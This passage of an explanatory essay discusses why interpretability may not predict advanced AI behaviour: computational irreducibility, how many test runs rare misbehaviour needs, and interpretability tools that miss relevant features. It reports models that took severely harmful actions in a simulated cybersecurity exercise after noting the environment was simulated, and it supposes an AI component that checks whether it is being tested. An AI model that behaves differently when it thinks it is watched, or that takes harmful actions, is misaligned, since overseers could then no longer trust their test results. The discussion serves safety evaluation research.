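*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 post, argues that there may be no shortcut to predicting a complex AI system in detail, because the system may be *computationally irreducible*. This means that no simplified model can skip the intermediate steps and still give the right answer, whereas an astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without working through every day in between. The post cites ecologists who think that many ecosystems are irreducible, and argues that an advanced AI interacting with its surroundings probably would be too. If so, the most efficient way to find out what the AI will do in an environment is to run it there.

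The argument still allows for broad predictions. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and biologists can explain why most sexually reproducing species have about as many males as females. According to the post, predictions about AI will probably be similarly limited, and studying a network's parts in detail is unlikely to improve them much.

A commenter replied that some of the most important predictions are broad. Someone who roughly understands how the chess program AlphaZero works can predict that it will win, even though nobody can say which moves it will make without running it. Similarly, researchers might find a part of an AI that checks whether the AI is still in a test environment, and learn that the AI's behaviour depends on the result. The post's author accepted that broad predictions might be possible but remained fairly pessimistic about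 getting them from a network's internals.

The argument for irreducibility relies on an analogy with ecosystems and brains rather than a proof about neural networks. The line-break experiment is a small counterexample to the strongest form of the claim, because Gurnee and colleagues predicted the effect of "@@" before they ran the model on it. But they predicted one decision in a short text, while the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

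Running a language model on one prompt is also cheap, so irreducibility would matter little if there were only a few prompts to try. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens. Rare behaviour is another difficulty. If a model misbehaves in a fraction q of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent runs is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If a behavior occurs with probability q in each run, the chance that n independent runs all miss it falls below 5% only when n reaches about 3/q. To have a 95% chance of catching something that happens once in 10,000 runs, a tester would need about 30,000 runs, all of them in the right kind of situation.

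Creating the right situation safely is hard. Anthropic built a simulated version of the cybersecurity exercises, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Whenever the newer models did so, they had first written, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave quite differently on real systems. Testing them on real systems would give a better answer but could cause the harm that the test was meant to prevent.

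### Ruling out whole classes of behaviour

Developers might not need to know exactly what a model will do if they could establish that it will never do certain things. If a language model lacked something essential for a kind of misbehaviour, they could predict that it wouldn't misbehave in that way even in a new situation, just as we can predict that a cat won't taste the sweetness of a new sweetener because its sweet receptor is broken.

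The difficulty is showing that the model has no other route to the same behaviour. Hummingbirds detect sugar without the usual sweet receptor, and the networks that classified parentheses may have had backup parts. Current tools can also miss something that is present, as two cases from Karvonen and colleagues' study illustrate.

In one case, Gemma recommended a chatbot model that cannot generate text. The natural-language autoencoder's output gave no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from those that cannot, so Opus correctly concluded that reminding Gemma what a chatbot has to do would not change the recommendation. In the other case, Gemma had to write an introduction to a story about a television star who "gave the crew more than expected", and it invented a tale of secret charity. The autoencoder's output gave no sign that the word "crew" mattered, so Opus predicted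 that replacing it with "fans" would make no difference, but with that change Gemma no longer wrote about charity.
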